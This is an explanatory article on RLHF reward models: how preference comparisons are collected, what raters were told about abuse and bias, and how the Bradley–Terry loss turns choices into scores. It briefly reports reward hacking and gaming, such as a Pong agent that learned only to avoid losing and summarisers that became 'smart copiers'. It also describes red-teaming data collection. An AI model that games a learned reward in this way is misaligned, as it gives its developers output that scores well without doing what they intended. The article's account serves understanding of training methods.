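# Reward models trained on human preference comparisons, and how they steer language models toward following guidelines and away from abuse and bias

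## What is a reward model, and why not use human judgement directly?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on records of people's choices between responses, so that it gives a higher number to the response people would prefer. They then use that number in place of human judgement while training a language model, the system that answers users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

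Developers use RLHF to give a model a friendlier tone or improve its summaries, for example. They also use it to get a model to follow guidelines, which are written rules about how it should respond, and to keep it from abusing people or treating some groups worse than others. Neither a computer program nor a team of people can easily supply the reward directly for these last two purposes, so developers use a reward model instead.

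### What a base model learns

Chatbots start out as base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of their output. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Aalto University's course notes *Instruction tuning and RLHF* describe a similar failure, in which a base model responds to a question with more questions of the same sort, since those are also a plausible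 continuation of the text.

Suppose a user calls the assistant a useless heap of junk and demands that it fix a spreadsheet formula that is showing an error again. Insults on public forums tend to draw insults, so likely continuations include a retort, as well as a second angry complaint. Help with the formula is only one of many possibilities. If the text a model learned from links a group of people with crime or stupidity, continuations that repeat the link also become likely.

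This happens even when training works as intended. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", and that making a model bigger does not by itself solve the problem. Training on better examples helps but leaves part of the problem in place. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that training a model to imitate human text rewards it for copying the poor examples along with the good ones. The imitation objective also doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

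### Why a program cannot supply the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for its output, so it needs no example text to copy, but it does need a way to produce the score. An Atari game already displays one. In school mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, but this doesn't always work well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions proofs and answers with many equivalent forms as cases where a rule is hard to design.

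Rules work much worse for judging replies to the angry spreadsheet user. A list of forbidden words would catch the crudest retorts, but it would also penalise a response that quotes the insult to set it aside. It would allow "Perhaps spreadsheets are too much for someone like you", which contains no rude word, and it would miss politely worded stereotypes. Civility and fairness cannot be expressed as deterministic rules. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes rewards from rules as precise and interpretable but "limited to aspects expressible as deterministic rules".

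Programming a score that rewards the behaviour people want can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which one, and a rough approximation will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without being what anyone wanted. In summarisation, the usual automatic metric is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues optimised some summaries for ROUGE and others for the score of a reward model trained on human choices, and people judged the second set to be better.

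### Why people cannot score everything

People can easily tell that the remark about spreadsheets is an insult, so the obvious plan is to hire raters and use their verdicts as the reward. Raters are people paid to compare or judge responses, and many papers call them labelers or annotators.

Using human judgement directly is difficult because reinforcement learning generates a huge number of responses, most only slightly different from earlier ones, and each needs a score before the algorithm can learn from it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran their training for 2 million responses. They had 60,000 human judgements for summarisation tasks and as few as 5,000, or one for every 400 responses, for simpler tasks of style.

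Training has since grown. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, gives a batch size of 8,192 samples, with 16 responses generated for each, in a stage that covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two very short video clips. At five seconds each, 8,192 judgements alone would take one person more than eleven hours, for one batch of many. Responses in this training can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, which nobody could read in five seconds.

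A reward model gets around this by using a limited number of human judgements to produce a function that a computer can apply as often as needed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a game supplies points. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the reward model supplies it instead, and developers can shape that model. Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a reward model cut the amount of human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. The language model then trains against predictions of human judgement, including any errors in them.

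### The three stages, followed through one case

Ouyang and colleagues described the sequence of training steps that became standard for assistants. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, hired about 40 contractors as raters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. As far as anyone knows, their data did not include the spreadsheet user, but the case is easy to trace through their procedure.

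In the first stage, raters write demonstrations of the responses they would like to see. For the angry user, a rater might ignore the insult and explain that the formula is dividing by an empty cell. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts at this stage, some written by raters and the rest submitted by users of OpenAI's service. The base model then trains on the demonstrations, still by predicting the next token but on much better text. Afterwards it answers like an assistant most of the time.

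The recipe continues past demonstrations because they have limits. Each one shows a single acceptable response but doesn't show which others would be bad. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from the ones people dislike. Recognising a good response is also often easier than producing one. That was part of the original case for learning from preferences, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't perform it.

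In the second stage the model from the first produces several responses to the same prompt, and a rater orders them. Imagine four for the spreadsheet user:

- a correct fix with a sneer attached;
- a correct fix in a neutral tone;
- a refusal to help until the user apologises;
- a long apology followed by a formula that does not work.

Raters should put the second of these first under almost any instructions, but the order of the rest depends more on the guidelines. If the guidelines require the assistant to stay civil under provocation, raters will rank the sneering response lower even though its formula is right. If the guidelines put usefulness first, raters may rank it above the apology. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts.

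These rankings are the training data for the reward model. Developers usually build this model from a language model, because judging a response requires understanding it. They replace the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number as a score. They then train the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. A simple formula links the difference between two scores to the probability that a person would choose one response over the other. The reward model can be smaller than the language model it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for a language model with 175 billion, because this saved computation and they had found training reward models at the larger size unstable.

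A reward model should be judged by how well it scores responses no rater has seen, because users will think of insults that appear nowhere in the data. If the network has learned only that certain phrases about spreadsheets go with a low rank, it is of little use when a rude user asks about taxes.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here an action is a whole response. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds, probability shifts from the sneer to the neutral fix. A penalty keeps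 the policy near its starting point so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well.

Raters and their guideline play no direct part in this last stage. What the guideline said about insults affects the policy only if raters applied it, their choices reflected it, and the reward model learned it from those choices. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's responses and training a new reward model on them, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had been through only the first stage.

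Raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Where the method came from

Earlier systems had learned from human ratings, but they were small. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method could be practical for deep neural networks. A person watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. With 700 such choices, the robots did nearly as well as when they trained on the true reward. With 5,500 choices, the system matched ordinary training on some Atari games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The most persuasive demonstration was of backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring. A one-legged robot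 learned to do them from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

In the same experiments, a system playing Pong sometimes kept up endless volleys when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, because the predicted reward captured only that half of the game. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

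Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models, using a version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred it to the original 86% of the time. The summarisation models did less well, becoming what the paper calls "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and some raters may have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. If so, their shortcut trained the models to copy, and they liked the resulting summaries.

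Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). They used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

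In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from this one task to whatever users asked, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made RLHF widely known. In 2026 such reward models are one source of reward among several. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes training that uses automatic checks for tasks that allow them and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that do not. Language models now do some of the judging too, by grading responses against written criteria, a form of AI feedback that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Developers still use human choices, though. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an RLHF stage using human preference data follows training on checkable tasks.

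## What are raters asked to compare, and what are they told about abuse and bias?

A guideline reaches the reward model only through raters' choices, so its effect depends heavily on which responses raters compare and what they read beforehand. Two projects from 2022 documented both in detail. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened its raters and gave them long written instructions, while Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what counted as harm.

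### How OpenAI collected rankings

Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a recurring notice warned that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal details out of the training prompts. OpenAI's contractors still read what users write, and Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that the ChatGPT conversations they see can include sensitive personal information.

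Some prompts were bound to be unpleasant, so OpenAI chose its contractors with a test. Candidates marked which texts in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to stir strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political, for example, and the researchers compared these marks with their own. Candidates also ranked responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because it could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that would collectively notice insults to many kinds of people. Candidates needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers, though the final selection was partly subjective.

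For each prompt, a rater first graded the quality of each response separately, from 1 to 7. The rater also marked, yes or no, whether the response failed to follow the instruction, made something up, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, or denigrated a protected class (a group that the law protects from discrimination, such as a religious or ethnic group). Then the rater ranked all four to nine responses, with ties allowed.

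The reward model learned from the rankings alone, so a response that denigrated a group lost reward only if the rater ranked it low. OpenAI used the labels to measure its finished models, but most of the harm labels came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had asked raters for a more general label, "potentially harmful", but dropped it because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

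In its published instructions, OpenAI asked raters to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Harmless responses treat people with kindness and respect, avoid "using biased language against a particular group", and contain nothing abusive or threatening. When these aims conflicted, raters were usually supposed to choose the more truthful and harmless response. They could still choose a more helpful response if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

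Those instructions date from the final evaluation. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and left for later the difficult design decisions that the opposite order would require. InstructGPT's reward model learned from these earlier judgements, and putting helpfulness first favours the sneering but correct fix for the angry spreadsheet user. Under the later instructions, that response's rank would depend on whether the rater considered the sneer a slight or a serious harm.

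### How Anthropic collected choices

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to test a training method, and they say that defining "helpful" and "harmless" was not their goal. They mostly let crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, interpret the two words as they saw fit. Their hope was that a large and varied collection of ordinary judgements would be worth about as much as a smaller one that somebody had carefully checked. (DeepMind went the other way with its chatbot Sparrow and asked raters about one written rule at a time.)

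At each turn of a conversation with the model, a worker typed a message, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In a helpfulness session, the worker asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In a red-teaming session, the worker tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic then trained the reward model to give the less harmful response in each red-teaming pair the higher score.

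Picking the worse response let workers draw out the model's worst behavior. Bai and colleagues later advised against this because they believed the practice had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red teaming. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for red teaming. Workers could also say how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

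For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers gave them a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per conversation. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so a fairly small group decided what "harmful" meant in practice.

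Workers interpreted the red-teaming task in very different ways. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the public version of the data and sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, violence and drugs. One topic was "irrelevant", for prompts such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked the assistant what it would write while eating alphabet soup. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half of the data than in the helpfulness half, presumably because some workers were trying to provoke prejudice.

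### Why raters compare responses

Both companies could have trained on grades, and OpenAI did collect them. But raters differ in strictness, so one rater's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3, and the same rater may be stricter on some days than on others. When one person compares two responses to the same prompt, that strictness applies to both and largely cancels out. Bai and colleagues also expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalise. Rudeness seems a good example, because most people can tell which of two replies is ruder, even though few could say how many points to deduct for a sneer.

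Some of Anthropic's results also suggest that people have trouble agreeing on the finer steps of a scale. Ganguli and colleagues tried asking workers to rate how harmful the responses were and saw no clear signal in the answers. They also had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and grade, from 0 to 4, how far the worker had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. This doesn't test grades against comparisons directly.

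Ranking also saves time, because the rater reads the prompt only once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The pairs overlap, so 36 pairs from one ranking give the reward model less information than 36 separate comparisons would.

The main drawback of comparisons is that they only show which response is better, and both may be bad. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the responses labelled as the less harmful of a pair in Anthropic's data. They judged 11.8% acceptable, because the assistant had declined or had explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing stray punctuation. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred because the alternative was worse. These exact shares depend on the researchers' own judgement, since they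 labelled the responses themselves.

A reward model can still learn from such pairs that a mild insult is better than a vicious one, but it learns much less about how to respond well to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teaming data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), adds that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

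### How often raters agree, and what that allows

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters in a separate group, whose choices were not used to train the reward model, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

These figures limit how accurately a reward model can predict an individual rater's choice. When raters disagree about a pair, the best the model can do is predict the more popular choice, and how often that is right depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair divides raters in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement means that about 84% of raters favour the more popular response (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so a perfect reward model would match an individual rater about 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on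 about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate is the same, but a perfect reward model would match an individual rater only about 73% of the time. Any other pattern gives a ceiling between these two.

To test their reward models, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained the models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6%. If OpenAI measured agreement and accuracy on similar pairs, this is close to the lower ceiling, and better training could have added at most about 11 or 12 percentage points for the familiar raters. The rest of the gap to 100% is disagreement among people.

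Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where researchers and crowdworkers made the same choice in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor. They had not selected workers for agreement. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement might have removed some of the most useful workers. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A likely reason is that random mistakes by individual workers partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

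Errors that many raters share do not cancel out. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses with broken web addresses, apparently because they hadn't checked them. High agreement is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement. OpenAI's second group of raters agreed more often than the first, even though it had not taken the screening test. Raters may also agree because they use the same tool. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI. If two raters ask the same chatbot which response is better, they will probably agree, but developers will learn little about what people prefer.

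### What companies have told raters since

Both sets of instructions are now several years old. Much of what the public knows about newer ones comes from leaks and from workers who talked to journalists, so it is incomplete. It is also often unclear whether the raters' work trains a reward model or is used in another stage of training.

In July 2025 the magazine Inc. found that Surge AI, a large data-labelling company, had left its safety guidelines for contract workers open to anyone with the link. According to a repost of the article, *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the document dates from July 2024 and covers subjects including hate speech, violence, sexual content and medical advice. Futurism reports that Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary to train commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Anyone working from that document had far more guidance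 on hate speech than Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2022.

Rachael Sawyer, who rated output from Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic, gave the Guardian the clearest account of the rules on slurs. ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025) quotes her as saying that the model once could not use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, she said, it could repeat a slur that the user had typed but could not produce one itself, and similar rules applied to harassing speech, sexism and stereotypes. The change is reasonable in that a model that can never repeat a slur will struggle to translate or discuss a message that contains one. But a model that repeats a user's stereotype may also be endorsing it, and a rule based on who said it first doesn't separate endorsement from translation or discussion.

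Meta's rules permitted more. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that sets out, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules banned hate speech, but Global News reports an exception for "statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". They did not allow content that would "dehumanize people", according to Gizmodo, but did allow a claim that one race is less intelligent than another. An OpenAI rater in 2022 would presumably have labelled that claim as denigrating a protected class. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed passages about romantic conversations with children, but it had not revised some of the other passages Reuters asked about.

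Business Insider, in a report reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*, describes a project on "political neutrality" that began in late 2024 at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Workers wrote questions to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, and then adjusted its answers. The company told them to watch for political correctness, such as unprompted use of the term "LGBTQ+", and to avoid too much caution on subjects that might offend people. In 2022, OpenAI's raters had simply marked whether a response expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. Raters at the two companies could follow their instructions correctly and still choose differently between the same two responses.

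### What reading abusive text does to raters

To produce red-teaming data, people spend hours drawing abuse out of a model and reading it. Ganguli and colleagues were worried about this, so they interviewed people who had managed content moderation at large technology companies. They then warned workers clearly about what they might see, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and suggested taking breaks and mixing in other tasks. Reviewers who read other people's conversations could preview the harmful text and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff.

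After ten tasks, reviewers could fill in a survey about their feelings, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers said they found the work fun. These results are encouraging, but they cover a small amount of work by people who had accepted the warnings and could stop at any time. Anyone who found the material distressing may have left before the survey or ignored it. OpenAI also surveyed its InstructGPT raters, and nearly all of the 19 who replied said they enjoyed the task. None of the reported questions was about upsetting content.

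The interviewees had also warned that strict quotas add to the stress of viewing harmful material. Anthropic paid its red-teamers at or above California's minimum wage, but most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some finished tasks faster by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another.

Conditions elsewhere appear to be worse. Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, expected a writing job when a recruiter contacted her in 2024, according to the Guardian article reposted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. Her work sometimes included flagging violent and sexually explicit text from Gemini, and Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* quotes her as saying that she got no warning or consent form. Communications Workers of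 America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers from a technology workers' union and the group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and a lack of mental health protections among their problems. In Kenya, workers who train and moderate AI have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight low pay, according to Koebler (2026), *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

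These workers' accounts and the campaign's findings describe people who lacked the choices that Anthropic's reviewers had. The Guardian reported that raters at GlobalLogic learned in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts on subjects they knew little about. The accounts and findings don't measure how common psychological harm is or how long it lasts.

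## How do comparisons become a score?

The raters' records show which response a person chose but contain no scores. Training has to find a function that scores every response so that the scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

### A language model with a different last layer

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and recalculates the list layer by layer. By the last layer, the list at each position summarises that token and everything before it. In a base model, an output layer turns the list into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that output layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.

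Every token has such a list, but the scoring layer usually uses only one. The common choice, described in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, is the list at the token marking the end of the text. These models process text from left to right, so only the final position reflects the whole prompt and the whole response. For the angry spreadsheet user, that includes the insult, the fix and the tone of the reply.

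The rest of the network keeps what it learned earlier. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already write summaries and gave the new layer random weights, so its first scores were meaningless. Training then adjusts the new layer and, usually, all the layers beneath it. The earlier training matters because predicting text already requires a network to distinguish a sneer from a neutral sentence. A few tens of thousands of comparisons would probably be far too few to teach that from scratch.

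### From two scores to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and chess ratings rest on the same mathematics. In its original form, every competitor has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A reward model's score is the logarithm of this strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

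P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A and B are two responses to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person would choose A is P = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. It converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gap as the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other, so a gap of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1.

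Training also needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the records. For one pair, this measure, called the loss, is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the score of the response the rater picked, r(rejected) is the score of the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The part after the logarithm is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so a useful one must have a lower average loss. The scores with the lowest average loss make the whole set of recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical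 method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose that, partway through training, a reward model scores a calm, helpful reply to the spreadsheet user 2.0 and a curt reply 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the calm reply is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

If the rater prefers it, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the rater picks the curt reply, to which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70.

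The training algorithm then changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, which in both cases pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal force. That force is 1 minus the probability the model had given to the rater's choice. The table shows the result if the algorithm could move each score directly by a tenth of that force.

| The rater picks | Loss | Force | Calm reply | Curt reply |
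|---|---|---|---|---|
| the calm reply | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.0 → 2.018 | 0.5 → 0.482 |
| the curt reply | 1.70 | 0.82 | 2.0 → 1.918 | 0.5 → 0.582 |

The surprising choice moves the scores more than four times as far as the expected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats this as a benefit, because training concentrates on difficult pairs and largely ignores those the model already predicts with confidence. But if a rater accidentally clicks on the wrong response in an obvious pair, that mistake moves the scores almost as far as any single comparison can.

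If many raters judged this same pair and 82% picked the calm reply, the frequent small pushes that widen the gap would cancel the rare large ones that narrow it, and the gap would stay at 1.5. If only 60% picked it, the gap would shrink to about 0.4. If everyone picked it, the scores would keep moving apart until training stopped. Lambert notes that developers usually train on each comparison only once, to avoid fitting the data too closely.

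In practice, hardly any pair gets that many raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward models with a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank chatbots. The leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately.

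The network avoids this problem by computing every score with the same weights. When the algorithm raises the score of the calm reply, it also raises the scores of other replies that the network represents in a similar way, including replies to users who are rude about their taxes. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts estimating a new team's ability from its players and funding before it has played a match. The estimate is less reliable when a reply has little in common with those in the comparisons, but the network still gives that reply a score.

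### Using a whole ranking

The loss above compares two responses, but OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine at a time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over all the pairs in each ranking.

Suppose a rater ranks the four replies from the earlier example in this order, from best to worst: the neutral fix, the sneering fix, the refusal, and the long apology with a broken formula. Each reply appears in three of the six pairs. The neutral fix wins all three, the sneering fix wins two, the refusal wins one, and the apology wins none. If all four scores start out equal, each pair pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down with a force of 0.5, so the totals are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 before averaging. The first step therefore spaces the replies evenly, even if the rater thought the first two were nearly equal and the last two were useless.

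The researchers first split the rankings into pairs, shuffled all the pairs together and treated each pair as a separate example. This caused the reward model to overfit within a single pass through the data. It fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new cases. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the algorithm could adjust the weights for the same text eight times.

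Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together and adjusting the reward model once per group. It stopped overfitting and predicted new choices much better. The change also saved computation, because the model processed each of the nine responses once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating training, since a ranking of nine would otherwise count six times as much as a ranking of four.

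### What the number means

A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Adding 100 to the scores of both replies leaves the gap at 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Training therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' demonstrations.

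A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that a response is acceptable. Similarly, if a reply about spreadsheets scores 2.0 and a reply about taxes scores 1.2, we can't conclude from the formula that the first is better.

In practice, though, scores for different prompts do carry some information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30% of responses that the model scored highest. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and those kept had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This removes differences in level between prompts without changing the order of the responses to any one prompt, but the average rating of the selection fell with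 every model, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairwise preferences.

A likely explanation is that the shared weights carry some of what the network learns about quality from one prompt to another. But this transfer is a by-product, and developers can't rely on it. In a second experiment, models trained only on differences within a prompt were the best at ordering responses to the same prompt, but they were worse at picking good responses from the whole pool than models that had also learned each prompt's average rating.

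The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better they think it is. Suppose every rater prefers a reply without a typing error to the same reply with one, and every rater also prefers a polite reply to an abusive one. The loss then widens both gaps in the same way, although the second difference matters far more. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the standard loss for treating all pairs alike, regardless of the difference in quality. One remedy is to add a margin, a minimum gap that the loss requires when a rater reports a strong preference. This only works if developers ask raters how strong their preferences are.

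The records also leave out the reason for each choice. A rater may pick the calm reply because its formula works, because it ignores the insult, or because it is longer and looks more thorough. The loss is 0.20 in all three cases. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as a weighted sum of a response's qualities, and notes that the data contain neither the qualities that decided a choice nor their weights. The network can only infer them from patterns across many pairs. If the polite replies in the data are usually longer too, the comparisons can't show whether raters preferred politeness or length. Separating the two requires pairs such as a brief, courteous reply against a long, rude one. Trained reward models do pick up unintended preferences, as a later section describes.

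A reward model combines politeness, length, accuracy and decency into one score, so a response can make up for a lack of one with more of another. A sneering reply with an excellent fix may get the same score as a courteous reply with a mediocre one. Raters' choices set these trade-offs implicitly. A single score learned from ordinary comparisons doesn't guarantee that abuse will count against a response no matter how useful it is, even if the developer wants it to.

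### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple account of how people choose, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Each response has one true value, the same for everybody. A rater perceives this value with some personal error and picks whichever response seems better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds the condition that the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. The probability of choosing A over B is then exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

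Nobody has shown that raters' errors follow this distribution. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older formula, which gives a very similar curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) does not choose a curve in advance. It assumes only that a larger gap never makes the better response less likely to win, and estimates the curve from the data while training the language model directly. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps.

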